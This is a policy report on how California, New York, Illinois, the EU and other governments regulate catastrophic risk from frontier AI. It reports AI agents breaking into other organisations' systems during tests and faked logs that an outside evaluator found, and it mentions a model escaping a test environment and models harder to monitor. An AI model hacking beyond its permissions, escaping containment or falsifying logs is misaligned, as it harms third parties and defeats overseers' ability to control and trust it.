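State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible because that bill's definition of a safety incident included events that only raised the risk of a critical harm. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but did not consider the work finished.

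Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local, but in August it had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert thought the request might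 also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards.

Conduct that causes harm outside SB 53's definitions can still break other laws. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026), and Bonta called the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms the public at large, does not require 50 victims.

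### Why long-term risks escape the definitions

The Hugging Face hack was an event with a victim and a date, but some harms build up gradually. Suppose a city council starts using AI to draft its budget, then to decide benefit claims, then to plan roads and schools. Each step is lawful and saves money, but after twenty years no official can do the work or judge whether the AI's advice is good. The council can still switch the system off in theory, but the city would stop working if it did.

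SB 53's definition does not cover any part of this story. There is no single incident, and a loss of influence is neither an injury nor damage to property. The AI has not evaded anyone's control, because people handed control over. The EU Code fits a little better, but its loss-of-control risk concerns people's ability to direct or shut down a *model*, and the council formally still has that ability. A regulator would have to rely on the EU AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" and show that the harm came from the capabilities of particular models.

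Concentration of power is difficult to cover for a different reason, because a company can gain enormous power legally. If one developer's AI let it outcompete most other businesses, their lost sales would not normally count as property damage, and the fall in their share prices expressly would not. The state definitions also would not apply if the federal government lawfully used AI to gather power for itself. The Code mentions concentration of power, but it relies on a developer to assess how much its own success endangers society.

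Other long-term harms come from many small contributions. A hundred separate $50 million hacks would cost $5 billion, five times California's threshold, but none of them would count as catastrophic. It is also hard to say who caused a slow change. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the AI systems that had replaced human judgement, each could argue that the change would have happened without it. SB 53's test is a developer's own contribution to an incident, so it provides no way to combine the five companies' contributions.

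Legislators knew about slower harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, discussed systemic effects such as monopolistic markets and job displacement, according to *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. SB 53 draws on the report, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes neither effect.

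The statute can still cover an event that follows a long build-up. If a country came to depend on AI to run its power grid, and the AI then evaded its operators' control and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the event could meet every part of the definition. But the developer's duties would concern the blackout, not the years of growing dependence, when it would have been easiest to keep human operators trained.

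### The case for harms that a court can prove

Some people would deliberately leave out the slow harms. A company needs to know in advance what the law forbids, and a court needs something it can decide from evidence. Deaths, injuries and financial losses meet both needs, but "loss of human influence" does not, because people disagree about whether it is happening and many would welcome some of it. For example, a doctor who follows an AI's diagnosis may have less influence but healthier patients. A statute that punished developers for such changes would give officials wide discretion over which uses of AI to act against. Legislators can also deal with monopoly through competition law and with unemployment through taxes and benefits, without classifying either as catastrophic.

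Acting early can entrench bad rules, which is part of the evidence dilemma and also a reason for restraint. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". After the hack, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said federal regulation was better.

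These are good reasons not to fine a company for gradual social change. They are much weaker as a defence of the narrow incident definition, because a near miss can be as specific as an injury. For example, server logs will usually show whether an AI agent entered another company's servers without permission. OpenAI itself proposed monitoring break-ins of this kind as incidents.

For slow harms, a legislature could start by requiring measurement rather than imposing penalties. For example, it could require developers to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, without first deciding how much is too much.

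The high bar also works against the law's purpose of gathering evidence. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office interprets the statute to mean that the Hugging Face hack was not a critical safety incident.

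## What state laws in the United States require of developers

Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer must have a safety framework from the time it starts training a frontier model. It must produce further documents when it uses the model internally, releases it or discovers a serious incident. It also may not punish certain employees who report a danger. New York and Illinois have copied most of these duties.

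### Writing a safety framework and following it

The company must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The statute's text, archived by AGORA, lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no minimum standard for any of them.

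The choice of thresholds matters most, and companies can satisfy SB 53 with very different ones. One company might set its biological threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model that saved a trained biologist six months of work would not cross that threshold, even if trained biologists were the more likely attackers. Another company might set its threshold at a model that gives an expert any substantial help.

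The company also chooses what to do when a model crosses a threshold. It could delay the release, limit access to customers it has vetted, or just train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards. This may push companies towards similar practices, but the statute doesn't require them to meet any particular standard.

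No official has to approve the framework, and the developer doesn't have to send it to the state. The developer may redact anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 gives the state no express right to see the original, although the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit.

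The company must also follow its framework, so the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty if the company promised to have outsiders test every new model and then skipped the tests.

But a company can change its framework. It must review it at least once a year, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A company that dropped a safeguard on 1 March and released a model on 10 March might not have to publish the change until 31 March. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that the version still published does, since the company must publish a framework and comply with it.

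### Reporting on each new model

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In its report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a new model and its tests.

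The company decides which tests to run and how much detail to give. It also uses criteria from its own framework to decide which updates are substantial enough to need a new report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill that passed requires less information in these reports than earlier proposals did and omits requirements to disclose testing. A reader may therefore learn that a company found the biological risk acceptable without learning enough to check the finding.

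The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. This rule is useful because it covers statements in interviews and advertisements as well as in the required reports. It doesn't apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

### Sending the state summaries of internal risk

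While a model remains inside the company, the main document California receives is the company's regular summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to these summaries to staff who need the information.

SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain. A company could describe its tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, or it could write a page concluding that the risk is low. The company's framework determines how often and how thoroughly it assesses internal risk. The statute gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment or to test the model.

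### Reporting critical safety incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A developer's incident report has to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe how it will prevent a repeat. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

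The company is the first to judge whether an event meets the statute's narrow definition. If it decides the event does not, the office may never learn of it unless an employee or outsider reports it.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the act's own, which developers may then follow instead. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a company's obligations to the state can depend partly on contracts that may never be made public.

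### Protecting whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The protection does not cover reports to a newspaper.

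If a covered employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

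The dispute is over whom the whistleblower protection covers. In early drafts of the bill, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that whistleblowers would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause enough damage.

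Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if the protections covered too many people, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies. He said the sponsors also took the laboratories' worries about trade secrets seriously.

A covered employee can report a violation of the act before any harm occurs, and can report a catastrophic danger on reasonable cause, which is much less than proof. The Public Press reported that, apart from a predicted catastrophe, the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but the statute doesn't support this. The definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm, helps determine whose job is covered but doesn't limit what a covered employee may report.

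SB 53 also leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, including the right of employees without safety roles to report violations of the act. If an engineer on a product team learns that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, the general law should protect the engineer for reporting that violation. If the company never promised the test, the engineer may have only a well-founded fear about a lawful practice, and SB 53 protects that report only if it comes from someone with a safety role. Vague frameworks therefore weaken whistleblower protection as well, because they give employees fewer violations to report.

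The critics are right about that gap and about contractors. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets seems a weak reason for the gap, because the protected reports go to officials or people inside the company, and state law exempts the reports from public records requests.

### What New York and Illinois changed

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
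| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York's deadline is stricter than the table suggests because the 72 hours can start before a developer confirms an incident. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose a company sees strong evidence on 1 May and its investigators confirm the incident on 20 May. The report would be due in New York by 4 May. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 May and had until 4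 June.

The supervising office may matter more in the long run. The Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, such as what happened after an incident. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no such general power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Large developers will pay the new office's running costs.

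A large developer must also file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's main owners and people the state can contact, but contains nothing about the model's safety. It could still be useful because the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will see which companies accept that the law covers them.

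New York dropped its whistleblower section. Assemblymember Alex Bores's office said the state's labor law already covers "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. The Public Press reported that the labor law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As described, the law doesn't require a danger to more than 50 people, so it may protect some employees whom California's new section leaves out.

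Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 and generally chose the stricter version where California and New York differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law's main addition is an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

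The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. It reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no provision that expressly entitles them to the unredacted report.

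An auditor could discover that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, while California's officials might never find out. But the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, which lets the company choose its own thresholds. A company that carefully follows a lenient framework would probably pass.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that the infrastructure for credible audits of this kind doesn't exist anywhere. This is a serious practical problem, and delaying the audits until 2028 gives Illinois only 18 months from enactment to solve it. But few firms will train auditors if nobody has to buy audits, so a legal requirement may have to come first.

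### California's audit laws of September 2026

Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to have an audit.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop criteria for their competence and independence, and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Companies may therefore choose to be audited to strengthen their defence.

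The law creates a way to recognise AI evaluators, but companies can decline to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary, although it also presents the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" of AI.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would likely impair its independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

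These laws could help create the auditing profession that Illinois needs, but not quickly. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect the same day California's designation rules are due, and a year before the registry has to open.

### The first year under SB 53

Large developers needed few new practices to comply with California's law. The California Legislature found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly concluded that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The biggest change in 2026 was that a company covered by the law risked a lawsuit if it stopped publishing or ignored what it had published.

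What companies reported to the state is harder to judge. Incident reports are confidential, the first official summary is not due until January 2027, and the state did not treat the Hugging Face hack as reportable. In *Trust but Verify*, published in November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The report's title describes the theory behind SB 53, which is that the state should trust companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies should then verify what the companies claim. The statute provides for the trust but gives the state limited means of verification. The state can compare a company's public statements with its framework, read the confidential summaries, hear from whistleblowers and sue. SB 53 does not authorise anyone to inspect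 a laboratory, demand a model's activity logs or run tests on an unreleased model. In the Hugging Face case, an outside evaluator, METR, found the faked logs.

Ziosi and colleagues also call for a stronger system of evaluation and list basic choices California faces as it implements the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Few people have the expertise to make those choices, so the state has to recruit from the same small group as the companies it oversees. Of those who worked on the report, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI.

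### Enforceable promises without a minimum standard

The state laws make self-governance visible and partly enforceable, but they do not set a required level of safety. California's act penalizes developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework, but not for releasing a model that is too dangerous. Brookings therefore overstates the law when it describes California's catastrophic risk standard as turning abstract debates about safety into "a duty of care" that courts can evaluate. The Legislature did write that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put those words in the findings that introduce the act.

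The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, perhaps the most significant change to the bill according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, introduced *Senate Bill S10456*, which would order the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks. This suggests that the act does not already contain such standards.

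Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the omission, arguing that a narrow law focused on transparency leaves room for experiment and gives the state the data to address risks as they emerge. The evidence dilemma is also a reason not to write thresholds into law yet. Publication also lets researchers, customers and rival companies see which developers have promised less.

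Making promises enforceable without setting a minimum gives companies a reason to promise less. The Attorney General can more easily enforce a promise such as "we will not release a model that fails this test" than one such as "we will weigh the results carefully," which commits the company to almost nothing. A framework with almost no content might not qualify under SB 53, which defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But a company whose framework meets this loose definition could find that its model poses a grave risk, publish a summary of the finding, release the model as its framework allows, and still comply with SB 53.

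## What the European Union and other governments require

Unlike SB 53, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. It also lets the European Commission order a model off the market. Few other governments have rules this strict.

### From classification to the four duties

The EU process starts by classifying a model, either because it exceeds the 10^25 threshold or because the European Commission designates it. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

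The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission. A developer that argues in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk must prove it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject arguments that the developer has not sufficiently substantiated. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk once it finds out. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

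Once a model has this status, four duties apply, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
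- document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty, which the American state laws lack, applies whatever a company has promised in its own policy. However, Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, how many tests are enough or what makes security "adequate". Regulators can apply such broad terms to new technology without new legislation, but the terms also leave a company unsure of what it must do, and a regulator would have to argue each point against the company's lawyers.

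### How a voluntary code proves compliance with a binding law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on the EU's requirements. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, officials and civil society groups, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025.

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Code is therefore voluntary in the sense that a company may prove in another way that it has met the four duties. A signatory that ignores the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its main evidence of compliance.

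The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory has to work through these steps:

1. Identify the risks. The company must consider the four that the Code names, look for others, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm in practice.
2. Measure them. It runs tests such as benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
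3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria. The company must have set these in advance, in measurable terms based on what the model can do.
4. Add safeguards if a risk is too high, and repeat the assessment. The company should release the model only when every risk is acceptable.
5. Bring in independent external evaluators.
6. Report to the AI Office. The company sends a framework describing its general process, and a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.

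Suppose a company's criterion for cyberattacks is that the model must not be able to break into a well-defended corporate network on its own. If tests show that it can, the company might restrict dangerous requests and test again with the restrictions in place. It is not allowed to drop the criterion at that point. But the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the company could have chosen a laxer criterion from the start, such as one that rules out only models able to attack a national power grid.

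American state laws have the same weakness. In the EU, though, a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can object to it. If the AI Office thinks a criterion is too lax, it can argue that the company has not met Article 55's requirement to mitigate systemic risk, even if the company followed its own framework.

The requirement for external evaluation has two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which will usually be an earlier model of its own, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do this work.

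After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code's definition of a cybersecurity breach, unlike California's definition of a critical safety incident, includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

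The public learns less from the Code than from the state laws. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they need not do so for a model that is no riskier than those already on the market. California does roughly the reverse. Anyone can read a developer's framework, but the state has no express power to demand the tests behind it.

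### Who signed, and what refusal changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that addresses catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either.

Meta's refusal to sign doesn't remove any of the four duties, but it means Meta has to design and defend its own method of compliance instead of using one the Commission has already accepted. The Commission has also indicated that it may take tougher action against companies that didn't sign.

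A company might still prefer not to sign the Code. It could propose a cheaper method of compliance and wait for the AI Office to show that the method is inadequate, which would take up the Office's time and staff. The cost of refusing to sign therefore depends on how closely the Office examines companies that have not signed.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office exercises them in roughly this order:

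- It can demand documents and information under Article 91. A company that refuses, or answers misleadingly, can be fined.
- It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access needed under Article 92.
- Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can also fine companies for breaching the duties themselves. If a company under investigation voluntarily offers a commitment to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding on the company.

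No official has to approve a model before its release. The AI Office can act quickly only if it already knows enough about the model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to start with informal technical "compliance dialogues" with developers, and it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

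The powers cover current frontier models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but developers replace their leading models so often that this exception matters little for the most capable ones.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not weaken these duties. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51, 52 and 53, and the amendment did not roll back any provision already in force, including Article 55.

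If anything, the amendment strengthened the AI Office. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office should, with some exceptions, be the only supervisor of AI systems when the same corporate group develops both the system and the model it is built on. The Office can therefore examine both a company's model and the agent the company builds on it. Under another recital, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

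Staffing constrains enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel is open to anyone working with a provider, whereas SB 53's protections cover only employees with safety roles.

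### The first enforcement test

The AI Office's powers took effect days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a corporate blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

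The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly reminded companies in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

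In October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By late November it had asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

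*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission said it had so far sent the two companies only requests for information and was assessing their replies. The article also reported that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Office has therefore used its power to request information, but has not announced an order to change or withdraw a model.

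Any investigation would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The text supports both readings. The exemption is broad, but Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and that phrase would have very little effect if nothing before release counted. The Commission's case would be weakest against a model that never left the company, and strongest against one that was already on the EU market when it was tested or that the developer released there later. A company that sells a model after seeing it break out of a test environment can hardly claim that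 the break-out has no bearing on the model's risks.

Uuk also summarised an open letter from three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The letter argued that the Act has a more basic problem, because its most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The Office already has the legal power to do this under Article 92, but it is unclear whether 36 people can check the work of several of the world's richest companies.

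### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea has a binding duty that covers catastrophic risk, but only in general terms. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to AI systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold set by government decree. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and the decree adds further conditions. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

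Like Article 55, Article 32 requires a company to reduce risk and not just describe it. It doesn't list weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the ministry's guidance largely determines what a company must look for. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation. For a frontier developer, the order would matter far more than the fine for disobeying it, which is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

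China controls AI services more strictly than any of these governments, but its rules mainly address dangers other than catastrophic risks. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep prohibited content out of their models' answers, and those whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so internal use is not covered.

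These rules could stop a chatbot from publishing instructions for a weapon, because they ban content that endangers national security. They don't require a developer to test whether its model could help design a weapon or escape human control. Those risks appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a government-backed guideline whose second version came out in September 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies also signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include red teaming before release. China therefore addresses catastrophic risk mostly through guidelines and voluntary commitments, although the state has many informal ways to make a company comply.

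The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, and no British law specifically requires developers to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but needs the companies' agreement to do so. General laws, such as the one against computer hacking, still apply. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

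### What governments said to each other in 2026

Those principles are still at an early stage. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework, with independent oversight, for AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

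The EU has made a similar push. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The Paris Call of November went a little further than these proposals because governments and companies signed it, but it is also voluntary.

Statements by the United States and China matter most in practice, because the leading developers are in those two countries. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what these would be. His Treasury Secretary, Scott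 Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

None of this binds a company. The UN call and the Manchester Compact are proposals, and the American and Chinese leaders published no text that a court could apply. Even a treaty would normally bind only the states that joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, affects chemical companies because it requires each member state to ban chemical weapons in its own law.

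Such talks can still be useful. A channel for reporting incidents might let one government warn another about an AI agent attacking systems in both countries. Shared principles could also make national laws easier to pass, since legislators often fear that strict rules will drive developers abroad. But even if the G20 adopted the Manchester Compact in full, a developer in London would have no new legal duty until Parliament passed an act.

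## What the US executive can do without a new law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the executive branch relies on powers it already has. In 2026 it tested models by agreement with their developers, used Executive Order 14409 to set up a voluntary scheme for early access, and applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Only the export controls were binding, and they relied on a doubtful reading of the law.

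### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal tester of frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

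CAISI can't delay a release, whatever it finds, and a company that hasn't signed an agreement doesn't have to show it a model. The government might also know that a model did badly in a test without the public finding out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency. CAISI did publish some of its reviews, but in June officials told it to pause while they carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

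### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give officials up to 30 days' access to a covered model and work with them to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

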